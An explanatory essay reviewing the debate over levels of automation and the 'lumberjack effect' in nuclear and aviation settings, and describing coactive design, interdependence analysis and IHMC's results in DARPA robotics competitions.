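*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which eight licensed three-person crews worked through operating procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, by hand and with three degrees of software support. The data seem to date from 2002, and the researchers who collected them had not designed the experiment to test the lumberjack effect.

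Each run began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and required the crew to open and close 16 pilot valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a block valve in its place. Another fault, such as a leak or an electrical failure, occurred later, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Each of these events activated the pressure relief system again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve quickly to keep coolant from escaping and the temperature from dropping too fast.

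According to the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have had less workload and less situation awareness, and handled the fault worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect on workload, response time or performance. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose substantially with automation, which accounted for about 30% of the variation in the scores. But in line with the prediction, operators reported more difficulty working with the software, and felt more out of the loop, when it did more.

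Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected first that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, whereas in the experiment a valve failed and the procedure software kept working. They argued that software that helps a crew manage faults may well improve the crew's performance if the software itself does not fail. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve prevented the software from moving to its next step, so the crew did lose the software's support.

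Their measure of situation awareness is open to more serious criticism. After each run, operators rated how important various readings had been and scored points for agreeing with experts. Wickens and colleagues argued that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that by the end of a run, operators may have worked out what they had not understood earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire by arguing that pausing a realistic scenario to ask questions disrupts the work, and that the crews had been dealing with the fault throughout. These reasons explain the choice but don't show that the questionnaire measures moment-to-moment awareness. The rise in scores is therefore weak evidence that automation kept the operators better informed.

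The sample was also only eight crews, so a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their response to this critique. They added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave the analysis a 94% chance of detecting an effect, and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70). This is their best evidence, although the 94% depends on the size of the effect one expects, and a smaller effect might still matter in a reactor.

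The experiment did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning stated. It therefore couldn't test the full trade-off between better routine work and worse recovery, only whether recovery got worse.

Wickens and colleagues also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' opinions too readily. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that people may rate software badly because it is new or because they dislike automation. That is true, but experienced operators may also notice a weakness that doesn't show up in four test runs. If crews say they feel out of the loop, a plant manager would be unwise to ignore them just because their response times haven't changed yet.

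*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes further nuclear research. In one experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Participants worked alone and did not have to use the software. In another experiment, from 2009, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers found 17 cases in which operators had probably lost touch with the plant, but concluded after a closer look that performance had not declined as expected. The results of an experiment on automated emergency procedures were closer to the lumberjack effect. With high automation, operators performed well and had less workload but were less aware of the situation.

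Wickens and colleagues called it an open question whether their case holds in real workplaces, and they encouraged others to run more experiments like the nuclear one.

### What counts as a failure

Wickens's objection about the valve led to a wider dispute over what automation failure means. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that definitions had been either too narrow or too broad. Narrow definitions include only breakdowns of the automation itself, which excludes the stuck valve. Broad definitions include any behaviour the operator did not expect, so a pilot's misunderstanding of a working autopilot would count as an automation failure.

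They proposed classifying failures by how they happen. An elementary failure is the loss of one automatic function, such as when a program crashes. In a systemic failure, the automation works as designed but something it relies on is wrong, as when a faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX triggered a function that should have stayed off. Human-automation breakdowns come from a poor fit between the design and its users, such as when a design includes a mode that pilots can't see.

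The difference matters for prediction because most experiments use elementary failures, in which the aid suddenly stops for no reason the participant could discover, and the experimenter times the recovery. When a flight crew's automation is acting on a false altitude, the aid still seems to work, and the crew first has to realise that it is wrong. More automation might matter little in one case and a great deal in the other, but the usual experiments can't show which because they test only the first.

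The journal published fifteen commentaries, including one by Endsley. She agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures, but rejected most of their other arguments. She pointed out that the crews met a stuck valve in all four runs, so they were unlikely to be surprised after the first. She also suggested that people working through a checklist with no competing tasks are at less risk of losing track of what is happening, and that the software's display may have been good enough to keep the crews informed.

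Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews had plenty of competing work, since problems piled up during each run, and that repetition had not made the task easy. Some crews never thought of using the block valve, and others were slow to reapply the solution when circumstances changed. This answers the objection that the task had become too easy to reveal any difference. It doesn't show that the problems still surprised the crews, because a crew can expect trouble and still not know how to deal with it.

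Endsley's more general defence was that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic. More automation makes people likelier to lose track of the situation, and other tasks, training and the display raise or lower the chance, so a few experiments without the effect don't disprove it. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the published model predicts an effect of automation in general, without such conditions, and that its defenders should add the conditions or show that the model holds in realistic settings. Endsley's reasoning about probable effects is right, but an engineer designing a control room has to know whether it will be an exception, and she can't use the model to find out if its conditions are specified only after an experiment has failed to find the effect.

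Endsley also drew on a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents linked to automation, classifying 58% as cases in which pilots had lost situation awareness or were out of the loop. These pilots were experienced and doing real work, so the problem is clearly not an artefact of student experiments. However, the list doesn't compare aircraft with more and less automation, or include the flights on which automation prevented an accident. It therefore shows that pilots can lose track of automation, but not that each increase in the level of automation makes this more likely.

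The dispute has since spread to situation awareness. Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma argued in 2024 that human factors research relies on invalid concepts, and cited findings that measures of situation awareness track performance poorly. In reply, *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) accuses them of picking their evidence selectively. If the measures do track performance poorly, the fall in awareness in the meta-analysis and the rise in the nuclear experiment matter less than the researchers believed. The result to look at would then be performance after a failure, for which there is the least data from professionals.

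### Whether finer levels would predict better

Kaber opened an earlier debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018, defending levels of automation but making large concessions. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he admitted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, and that models based on human information processing might not describe what operators do in complex systems. He still wanted to keep levels because they are convenient and designers have nothing better. He proposed research on finer levels, which he hoped would match people's behaviour more closely.

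Wickens thought that simplifying the trade-off model and elaborating it could each meet some of Kaber's concerns, and Endsley also defended levels. Others doubted that refinement would be enough. Miller argued that discrete levels lose too much detail, and Johnson and colleagues wanted to base design on the interdependence of people and machines instead.

Jamieson and Skraaning were the most critical. They quoted a 1985 warning that methods for allocating functions need large amounts of human performance data, matched to the conditions of each new design, and that such data would probably never exist. They thought this had proved correct. They also quoted a 1963 suggestion that when long, hard work leads a field to a dead end, researchers should question their concepts rather than blame a lack of facts. Kaber had asked his colleagues not to discard what was valuable in the approach along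 with its flaws, and they replied that the approach was already 65 years old.

Finer levels would need much more data. Even three levels at each of the four stages give 81 possible designs, and an experiment like the one in the nuclear simulator compares four. Researchers could test fewer of the 81 if they had a theory of which differences matter, but the levels were supposed to provide that theory.

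Kaber's point that designers have nothing better is stronger than Jamieson and Skraaning allow. Engineers have to decide how much to automate even if the research is unfinished, and a model that usually gets the direction right is better than a guess. But a designer who believes the research has settled the matter may skip the simulator tests that would show how her own crews behave. The lumberjack effect is useful as a source of hypotheses to test, even if it is often wrong.

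Sheridan, who helped invent the levels, doubted that function allocation could become a science. Jamieson and Skraaning borrow his comparison with a bridge builder, who starts from subjective intuitions before turning to objective tools. But a bridge builder can calculate whether the first sketch will carry the load, while someone dividing work between a crew and its software has no similar calculation and has to try the division out.

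### Airlines, drilling rigs and design

The experiments are evidence about whether levels of automation predict human performance. The experience of airlines and drilling engineers is evidence about whether levels help people design or run systems. Levels could predict performance well without helping people design or run systems, or the reverse.

Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report on cockpit automation by a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Several airlines had first defined levels of automation in their policies as a simple hierarchy for pilots to follow. After trying these policies in training and in service, several concluded that the hierarchy did not exist. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. The airlines changed their rules to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

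They had difficulty because automation settings are only partially ordered. A pilot who flies by hand with the automatic throttle on is at neither a higher nor a lower level of automation than one who uses the autopilot and sets the thrust by hand. An instruction to "go down one level" when the workload rises would leave both unsure what to switch off. But the airlines' decision isn't evidence against the lumberjack effect, because the working group described how well a policy had worked and did not compare how pilots recovered from failures.

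Drilling engineers considered levels earlier in the process, while they were still designing their systems. A technical group on drilling automation discussed two of the scales, including Sheridan and Verplank's, over five or six meetings. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone in the room found the idea of levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was present, asked whether he had understood correctly, and Chapman said the group considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

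This is one critic's recollection of one meeting, and silence in the room is weak evidence of what engineers in general think. Still, the engineers had spent a fair amount of time on the scales and had no obvious stake in the psychologists' dispute. On the other side, Kaber could cite SAE International, which had adopted levels for driving. Neither case shows whether levels predict human performance, because carmakers needed shared names for their features and the drilling engineers wanted help building something.

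For a 1998 experiment on nuclear plant operation, experts sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the sorting against records of what the automatic devices had done. They tried many formulas based on how many controllers, protections and automatic programs had been active, for how long, and how often operators had stepped in. None reproduced the experts' sorting, and different formulas could produce almost any ranking of the scenarios. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the level of automation and so knows what it is. If nobody can tell what the level is in a working plant, a prediction based on it can't be applied there, even if it is true.

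Even if the lumberjack effect held everywhere, a designer would still need to know its size. For example, letting software act without approval might save a factory $2,000 a month but raise the cost of a failure from $50,000 to $200,000, because the operators would recover more slowly. The change would then be worth making only if the software failed less than about once every six years. The meta-analysis contains only rankings, so the designer can't use it to estimate amounts like the extra $150,000. It is a reason to find out how much slower the operators would be, which a simulator test with those operators could measure.

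Other design questions do not concern the amount of automation. While planning how crews would run highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and his colleagues had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with a single one that represents them all. They also had to decide whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation, and whether everyone should be able to follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation. In their review *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expect new reactors to be highly automated and their operators to need new kinds of information, so such questions will become more common. Two control rooms could have the same level of automation at every stage and still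 differ in whether the operator who has to close a valve has heard the software's message to a colleague.

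## How coactive design and interdependence analysis work

Coactive design is a method for identifying needs before the software is built, such as the need for the operator at the valve to hear the software's message. Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and Delft University of Technology developed it for people who work with robots. Its main tool is interdependence analysis, a table that records who can do each part of a task and who can help.

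### Interdependence before automation

In coactive design, the designer first works out how people and machines will depend on each other, then builds the machine's abilities to fit. A designer who works with levels first decides how much the machine should do, then works out how people will supervise it. In 2010, Johnson and colleagues called interdependence "the critical design feature" of sophisticated systems of people and machines. *The fundamental principle of Coactive Design* (2011) called it "a critical factor," which is easier to defend because cost and speed matter too.

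The order matters because both the helper and the recipient need the right abilities. As Johnson and colleagues put it, "one can only give if the others can take." A person can help a robot find its way only if the robot's navigation software accepts outside guidance. Suppose a hospital robot computes its whole route as it leaves the pharmacy. A porter who knows that a lift is out of order can't help unless the software can mark the lift as closed and compute a new route. Adding that ability later might mean rewriting the route planner. A designer who had listed the porter as a possible helper would have chosen a different planner at the start.

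In their work on coactive design, Johnson and colleagues accept that a machine needs some self-sufficiency and self-directedness before it can take part in joint work, but they object to making independence the only goal. They argue that function allocation focuses on self-sufficiency and adjustable autonomy focuses on self-directedness, and that neither gives the designer much reason to consider how the parties will work together.

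Johnson and colleagues' own history of drones limits the principle somewhat. Engineers first made drones self-sufficient at tasks such as stable flight, then considered what to let them do alone, and later considered how several drones could work as a team with their operators. Johnson and colleagues call this a natural process of maturation and concede that awareness of interdependence wasn't critical in the early stages. Engineers who can't yet keep a drone in the air can reasonably work on that first, as long as the flight software leaves room for the later stages.

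The nearest forerunner of coactive design is Terry Fong's robot, which asked questions so that a person could help with perception and reasoning. In 2014, Johnson and colleagues extended the idea to every kind of process, including sensing and acting, and to robots helping people. A robot might detect something its operator has missed, or hold a door open for her.

### Observability, predictability and directability

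Johnson and colleagues sort what the parties need from each other into observability, predictability and directability, or OPD.

Observability means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status visible to the others, along with what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. The others must also be able to notice and interpret the signals, so a fault light inside a closed cabinet doesn't make a machine observable.

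Predictability means that others can rely on a party's actions, and must take them into account, when they plan their own. It can come from a prior agreement, a model of how the other party behaves, or something as simple as a colour on a display, once the user has learned what it means.

Directability means that a party can direct others and that others can direct it. Direction includes commands, role assignments, suggestions, and warnings that lead someone to change course.

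A machine may have one of these qualities and lack another. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which scientists worked remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, which was a problem of observability. They didn't know why it made certain decisions, which was a problem of predictability. Some actions were outside their authority, which was a problem of directability. A live video link would have helped with the first problem and perhaps a little with the second, but would not have given the scientists more authority.

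The designer aims to provide enough OPD for the relationships she has chosen to support. More OPD can be worse, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. A hospital robot that reported every turn of its wheels would be highly observable, but the nurses would soon ignore it. If it changed course for anyone who spoke to it, it would be highly directable but might never reach the ward. How much is enough depends on who needs what and when, so a machine has no overall OPD score. The designer may not know whether a display is sufficient until somebody has tried to work with it.

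### The columns of the table

Coactive design has three processes. The designer identifies possible interdependence relationships and the observability, predictability and directability (OPD) they require, selects and implements mechanisms to support them, and evaluates how each mechanism changes the rest of the system. She usually goes through these processes more than once. She uses the interdependence analysis table in the first.

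The left side of the table resembles an ordinary task analysis. Its columns list the task, its subtasks and the capacities each subtask requires. A subtask may take up several rows because it requires several capacities. For example, a robot that picks up a mug has to recognise the mug, position its hand and check its grip.

The remaining columns set out alternative team roles. In each alternative, a different team member is the performer, who does the work. The performer has one column, and so does each teammate who might support the performer. With one robot and one operator, there are four columns: robot performing, operator supporting, operator performing, and robot supporting.

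The designer then colours each cell. The same colour has different meanings in the two kinds of column.

| Colour | Performer's column | Supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the work alone | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do the work, but not with perfect reliability | Help could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | The performer needs this help |
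| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues give the example of a robot that can lift 50 pounds. If the load is heavier, the robot is coded orange, and so is a person who can take the rest of the weight. A robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is yellow, as is a person who could point the mug out. A green performer needs no help, but a green supporter could still save time, for instance by finding a shorter route.

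The designer looks for three patterns in the table. The first is hard interdependence, in which a performer lacks a capacity that a teammate can supply. The other two are forms of soft interdependence, in which a performer is unreliable and a teammate could provide a check, or two parties can both do the work and might do it better together. If a supporter is marked red, the performer will have to manage without that teammate.

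The ratings are judgements, so two engineers could colour the same cell differently, and the one who built the robot might rate it more favourably. The categories are also broad. Yellow means less than perfectly reliable, so taken literally it covers nearly every person and machine, including a robot that misses one mug in ten thousand and another that misses every third. Tai (2021), an engineer at ST Engineering Land Systems, suggested exploring a table that doesn't depend on colour and that includes the required specification for each capacity. A specification such as "lifts 50 pounds to shoulder height" is easier to check than a green cell labelled "lifting," and people who can't distinguish red from green could read it.

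The performer's colours form an ordered scale from no capacity to full capacity, as a defender of levels might point out. But each colour rates one party's capacity for one piece of work, and nobody adds the ratings together, so the table doesn't rank whole systems. The supporter's colours record what the help would be for, rather than how much help someone gives.

The colours also don't show whether a party is willing or allowed to do the work. Johnson and colleagues' account of interdependence includes rules that permit or prohibit actions, but they rate only capacity. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, extend the table with willingness and external factors, such as permissions. They point out that someone may be happy to carry a heavy object with a robot but prefer to carry a light one alone. They also want people to be able to limit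 what a machine may do, for example in moral decisions, even if it has the capacity. If a hospital had a robot that could unlock the medicine cabinet but wanted only nurses to unlock it, a designer who looked only at the green cell would miss that restriction.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues evaluated their version in two interviews with two participants each and a focus group of five, using a search-and-rescue scenario. This can show whether people find the table useful, but not whether teams designed with it perform better. The evaluation also revealed a trade-off between the analysis's usefulness and the effort it takes. Their version replaces one rating with three, for capacity, willingness and external factors, and someone has to keep them all up to date.

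### Planning footsteps for a humanoid robot

The IHMC team used coactive design for the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 software competition. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had 28 powered degrees of freedom (roughly, joints), a stereo camera and a laser range finder. One task was to walk through mud, over hills and across debris. The organisers imposed a network delay of at least half a second.

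The table below applies Johnson and colleagues' method to walking across debris. They published a full table for another task, picking up a hose. The ratings marked "published" follow from what they wrote about walking, though they used words rather than colours. The other ratings are illustrative.

| Required capacity | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
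| Measure the ground | Green | Red | Red | – |
| Judge which ground is safe | Yellow (published) | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Place the footsteps | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Take the steps without falling | Yellow | Red (published) | Red (published) | – |

A dash marks a row in which the operator cannot be the performer at all, so there is nothing for the robot to support.

The last row has the clearest published basis. With half a second of delay, the operator could contribute little to the robot's balance, because it might already be on the ground by the time she saw it tip and reacted. Johnson and colleagues treated this as a case with only one option, and the team put much effort into making the walking algorithm reliable. A yellow performer with a red supporter is a warning to the designer that the performer will sometimes fail and nobody can help.

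Johnson and colleagues expected automatic obstacle avoidance to be fragile because it relied heavily on perception to judge the ground. The operator might recognise a loose plank that the software treats as solid ground. She might misjudge a slope on a screen, but the robot could measure it. The operator and the robot can therefore make each other more reliable.

In the example, the robot can compute a sequence of footsteps that its legs can reach, and the operator might save time by pointing out a shorter route. If she places the footsteps herself, she may put one too far away, so it helps to have the robot check them.

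The designer can now derive OPD requirements from the relationships she wants to support. For two of them, the requirements might be as follows.

| Relationship | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator helps robot judge the ground | She sees the robot's measurements and which patches it treats as safe | The robot always pauses before stepping on ground it has classed as doubtful | She can mark a patch as unsafe, and the planner then avoids it |
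| Robot helps operator place footsteps | She sees each planned footstep on a model of the ground | A footstep turns red if the legs can't reach it | She can drag a footstep to another place |

The first relationship adapts what Johnson and colleagues derived for Fong's robot. The operator could say whether an obstacle was passable only if she could see it, so the robot had to show it to her. Her answer had to affect where the robot went, and she had to be able to rely on the robot to ask before going ahead. The red footstep copies a display that the IHMC team built for the robot's arms, in which a virtual arm changed from green to red when the real arm couldn't reach the position.

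The operator is red in the row for measuring the debris because she can't do it herself, so she can judge the debris only if the robot sends her its measurements. A designer who considered each row separately might give her a button for marking unsafe ground but forget the picture she needs to use it.

### Sixteen ways across the debris

The table also shows the different ways the team could complete the task. Only the robot can measure the ground and keep its balance, but the team has four options for judging the ground: the robot alone, the robot with the operator's help, the operator alone, and the operator with the robot's help. It also has four options for placing the footsteps, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 pathways from the first measurement to the last step.

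On flat ground, the robot might judge the terrain and place the footsteps alone while the operator mostly watches. At the edge of the debris, it plans a route, the operator marks a loose plank, and the robot replans. Further on, the planner can't find a route between two beams, so the operator places six footsteps by hand and moves the one that turns red. In each case, the robot then takes the steps without her help. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the competition, where operators had little to do on flat, open ground and could become more involved on difficult terrain without a major change of mode.

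If a design supports more than one pathway, the operator and robot can continue when one fails. But the designer has to build and test each pathway, and the operator has to learn when to use it. The designer might not let the operator place footsteps without the robot checking them, since this seems to have no advantage over placing them with the check. Removing only that option leaves twelve pathways.

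The number of pathways rises fast in larger systems. Ten capacities with four options each would give more than a million. The table grows more slowly, but a team of five in which anyone could be the performer would still need 25 columns. A task with 30 capacities would then have 750 cells to rate, compared with 120 for a team of two. In practice, a designer would have to combine similar capacities and leave out unworkable alternatives before rating them, and doing so might remove a relationship that later turns out to matter.

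Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't directly address how to limit the time and effort that joint activity takes. They argue that the analysis helps designers focus on where the gains are likely to be largest. The footstep table partly supports this, since the designer can see that a better display would do nothing for the robot's balance. But the table doesn't show whether a week spent on the display for judging the ground would help more than a week on the planner.

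### Choosing mechanisms and checking what they change

Once the designer knows the requirements, she has to find mechanisms that meet them. Fong used a handheld computer that showed the operator a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. Johnson and colleagues consider this clearly sufficient but say other solutions would have worked too. They expect the choice of mechanism to remain "more of an art than a science." They judge a mechanism mainly by whether it meets the requirements, but also by whether it can serve several relationships at once. A regular progress update does this when one teammate needs to know the current status and another is waiting for the work to finish.

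For the hose task, the IHMC team built a virtual hose that the operator could drag into position over the live video or in a three-dimensional model of the scene. The robot couldn't recognise the real hose, so it relied on the virtual one to locate it. As the robot moved, errors in its estimate of its own position made the virtual hose drift away from the sensor data. This drift made the robot's error observable, and the operator could direct the correction by dragging the virtual hose back into place.

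The table also helped the team decide what to leave out. The operator could easily recognise the hose, and Johnson and colleagues judged that software would never be as reliable, so they didn't write any for that task. Neither the robot nor the operator was fully reliable at positioning the hand, so the team supported both, so that the operator could try if the robot failed.

The third process, evaluating change, is necessary because a new mechanism can disrupt relationships that worked before. The IHMC team learned this when they tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful sequence of actions as a script and playing it back. The robot could not verify its own grasp, and the operator had no chance to verify it because the script ran without stopping. After many failures, the team changed the script to run one step at a time and show each action in advance. This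 made the robot observable and predictable, but the operator still had to abort and write a new script if an action was wrong. The final version added directability by letting her change, repeat or skip a step.

The later scripts could still run all the same actions automatically, but the team had restored the operator's ability to take part when the robot's hand was in the wrong place. Yet on a levels-of-automation scale, the first script looks like an increase in automation and the later ones like a partial retreat.

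The table seems less useful as a forecasting tool in this case. According to Johnson and colleagues, it indicated what might go wrong with the script, but the team built the script anyway and discovered the problems through repeated failure. They also concede that a creative designer could have invented their mechanisms without coactive design. They claim that the method makes the reasoning repeatable and provides criteria for judging the result. The evidence from the script fits this modest claim, since the table at least helped to explain why each version was not enough.

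The ratings also go out of date. Johnson and colleagues made their hose table after they had built a basic interface with video, so they rated the remote operator as able to see the hose. Before the video existed, she couldn't see it. In the footstep example, a better vision system might change the robot's rating for judging the ground from yellow to green. Pausing at doubtful ground would then take time and prevent few falls. The operator's rating could change too, because she would get less practice at judging the ground if the robot seldom needed her to do it, just as Bainbridge's plant operators got less practice at the controls. A company that updates its robot's software every month therefore needs someone to review the table every month, so that the requirements still fit the robot.

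A change in one row can also affect others, but the table doesn't trace these effects, so the designer has to notice them herself. *Interdependence Analysis in collaborative robot applications from a joint cognitive functional perspective* combines the analysis with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which safety engineers use to study how variations in one function affect the functions connected to it. The resulting five-step method for collaborative robots should make these effects easier to find, but it gives the designer a second analysis to maintain.

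### The same task at Levels 3, 4, 5 and 8

On the ten-level scale, the robot would offer the operator a few footstep plans at Level 3 and only one at Level 4. At Level 5, it would carry out that plan if she approved. At Level 8, it would walk without her approval and report what it did only if she asked.

Suppose the robot suggests twelve footsteps, and all are good except the seventh, which is on a loose plank. At Level 5, the operator can approve the plan or refuse it. If she refuses, the robot may suggest the same plan again, because the level's description includes no way for her to say what was wrong. At Level 3, the robot offers a few plans, but all of them might use the plank. At Level 8, the robot acts without her approval, so she can't stop it from stepping on the plank and can only ask about the fall afterwards. A designer who had worked through the interdependence analysis table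 would have given her a way to mark the plank or move the footstep.

Defenders of levels can reasonably reply that each footstep is a separate decision and could have its own level, with the seventh at Level 1 (manual control) and the other eleven at Level 5. That would solve the problem of the plank, but the designer still couldn't work out from these levels that the operator has to see the ground under the seventh footstep, or that the robot should check whether its leg can reach the new position.

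The four levels also don't distinguish a robot that walks well from one that falls every ten metres. At every level, the robot has to balance itself and the operator can't help. The IHMC team treated work on the walking algorithm as critical, and that work would be equally necessary whichever level they chose.

If the designer builds the display and the editable footsteps, however, the operator can work in most of these ways without anyone choosing a level. She can approve a suggested plan unchanged, which resembles Level 5, or let the robot walk on flat ground without approval, which is close to Level 8. Levels can describe what she is doing at a given moment, but none obviously fits moving one footstep and leaving the rest.

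Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, in their 2018 reply to Kaber, distinguish comparing finished designs from guiding a design before anyone builds it. Levels are better suited to comparison. Once two footstep planners exist, a researcher can label one Level 5 and the other Level 8 and measure how well operators recover when each fails, as in the experiments on the lumberjack effect. But an engineer told to build a Level 5 planner knows only that the operator must approve the plan, and still has to decide what to display, when the robot should pause and which changes it should accept.

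Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also wanted to guide design, and proposed questions for designers about reliability and the consequences of errors. Interdependence analysis has no equivalent criteria for choosing among the sixteen pathways. A designer could sensibly use the table to find the options and their requirements, then use those questions to rule some of them out.

The table is the weaker tool for comparing finished products. A fire service choosing between two rescue robots could ask both manufacturers for their tables and compare them row by row. But it would get no overall score, and one manufacturer might rate as yellow what the other would rate as green. The fire service would still have to test both robots on the same pile of rubble with its own operators.

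## How well designing for interdependence has performed

Coactive design, like levels of automation, should be judged by whether it leads to better results. The evidence on levels comes mostly from small experiments with students. The evidence on coactive design consists of one such experiment and the results of the method's inventors in three robotics competitions between 2013 and 2015.

### Blocks World for Teams

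*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) examines what happens when a machine gains autonomy but no better way of working with people. The study used Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which a person and a software agent collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The two players can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in the room they are in. The agent never made mistakes and remembered every block it had seen, but it told the person only when it had finished a task.

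Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played the game once in each of four conditions.

| Condition | What the person told the agent to do | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each single action, such as entering a room | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Find a colour, or deliver it | Which room to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal | Everything |

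Johnson and colleagues ranked these conditions partly by Sheridan and Verplank's levels. The levels were little help in ranking the first two, since the person made every decision in both. The team therefore also used neglect tolerance, which is how long someone can ignore a robot before it becomes unproductive.

As autonomy rose, participants found the agent less demanding to work with and gave it fewer commands. They also felt less aware of what it was doing and would do next. The changes in workload and awareness were both significant at the 5% level, with test statistics of 34.2 and 49.7 against a threshold of 7.8.

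The effect on performance is much less certain. Johnson and colleagues predicted that the team would do best somewhere below full autonomy, because the loss of awareness would eventually outweigh the saving in effort. Average completion times followed that pattern, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical error added only about 30. Johnson and colleagues also note that full autonomy failed to give the fastest time for 83% of participants. But with four conditions, one would expect 75% by chance. The difference is 20 people instead of 18, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

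The errors fit the same pattern, though there were few of them. Players lost ten blocks in the experiment, five in condition 4 and three in condition 1. The agent also got in the person's way at doorways most often in condition 4. The two players sometimes wasted time by holding blocks of the same colour, almost always in condition 4, the only one where the agent chose which block to pick up. Fifteen participants thought the team had performed best in condition 3, and only four chose condition 4. One participant liked condition 3 because it was "automatic, but still have control."

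The experiment is good evidence that people lose track of an autonomous agent even when it works perfectly, but weak evidence that this slows the team. Three years later, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues nonetheless wrote in *RT4T*, a paper on a successor to the game, that they had seen performance turn down "in time, in error rates, and in user rankings," although they had repeated the p-value of 0.20 a few pages earlier.

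The experiment also didn't test the support for interdependence that coactive design recommends. Johnson and colleagues deliberately gave the agent no such support beyond its completion reports in any condition. A fifth condition could have had the fully autonomous agent announce "I'm fetching the red block" and accept a request to fetch another. If that had restored awareness without adding much work, it would have supported their theory directly. A defender of levels could claim the actual results too, because the lumberjack effect predicts that more automation reduces both workload and awareness.

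In a smaller study in the same 2015 paper, twelve people played the game in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60% of what they said was progress updates and reports of block locations, although they could have finished without either. Johnson and colleagues take the frequency of these messages as a sign of their importance. That is a reasonable guide to what an agent might report, but they don't say whether the teams that exchanged more of them finished sooner. A 2020 review by O'Neill and colleagues, summarised in *Two Many Cooks* (2021), did link greater interdependence and more communication to better coordination in teams of people and agents, though all-human teams still performed better overall.

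### First place in simulation

The IHMC team designed its footstep planner and virtual hose for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which drew 26 teams from eight countries. Each team had five attempts at each of three tasks: walking over rough ground, connecting a hose, and driving a car. An attempt could last up to 30 minutes and earn up to four points.

IHMC came first with 52 points out of 60. Worcester Polytechnic Institute was second with 39, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was third with 34, and the ninth team had 23. IHMC's and Worcester's robots each fell 12 times, fewer than any other robot in the top nine. IHMC scored all 20 points for walking and 19 for the hose, but only 13 for driving, where it had trouble getting the robot ready to drive once it was in the car. In one run, an arm got stuck in the back of the vehicle.

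To encourage autonomy, DARPA had limited how much data teams could send. Johnson and colleagues write that they accepted a penalty for using more data so that the operator could stay involved. They credit coactive design with letting the team do a task in several ways, recover when one way failed, and save development time by not writing software for things the operator did better.

Their records of the hose task give some support to the first two. The operator ran 50 recorded scripts over the five attempts. Half needed no intervention, and the team recovered from all eight that failed. For 99% of arm commands, the operator dragged a virtual arm on the screen. For the other 1%, she set the joints one at a time. Johnson and colleagues say they would have failed three of the five attempts without this second option. Those failures could have lost them up to 12 points, nearly their whole lead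 over Worcester.

The joint controls are the most persuasive detail in the case for coactive design, because they link a particular design decision to a particular result. A designer who judged features by how often people used them would have removed these controls. But a designer working from levels of automation might also have kept them, as a manual mode for emergencies. According to the records, having more than one way to move an arm helped, whichever design method led the team to provide it.

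### Second place with a real robot

At the Trials later in 2013, teams used real robots instead of simulated ones. They had up to 30 minutes for each of eight tasks: driving, crossing rough terrain, climbing a ladder, clearing debris, opening doors, cutting through a wall, closing valves and attaching a hose. The operator could not see the robot directly, and the link between them kept switching between a good state, with 1 megabit per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds, and a bad state, with 100 kilobits per second and a delay of 1,000 milliseconds. A one-megabit picture would take about a second to arrive in the good state and eleven in the bad one.

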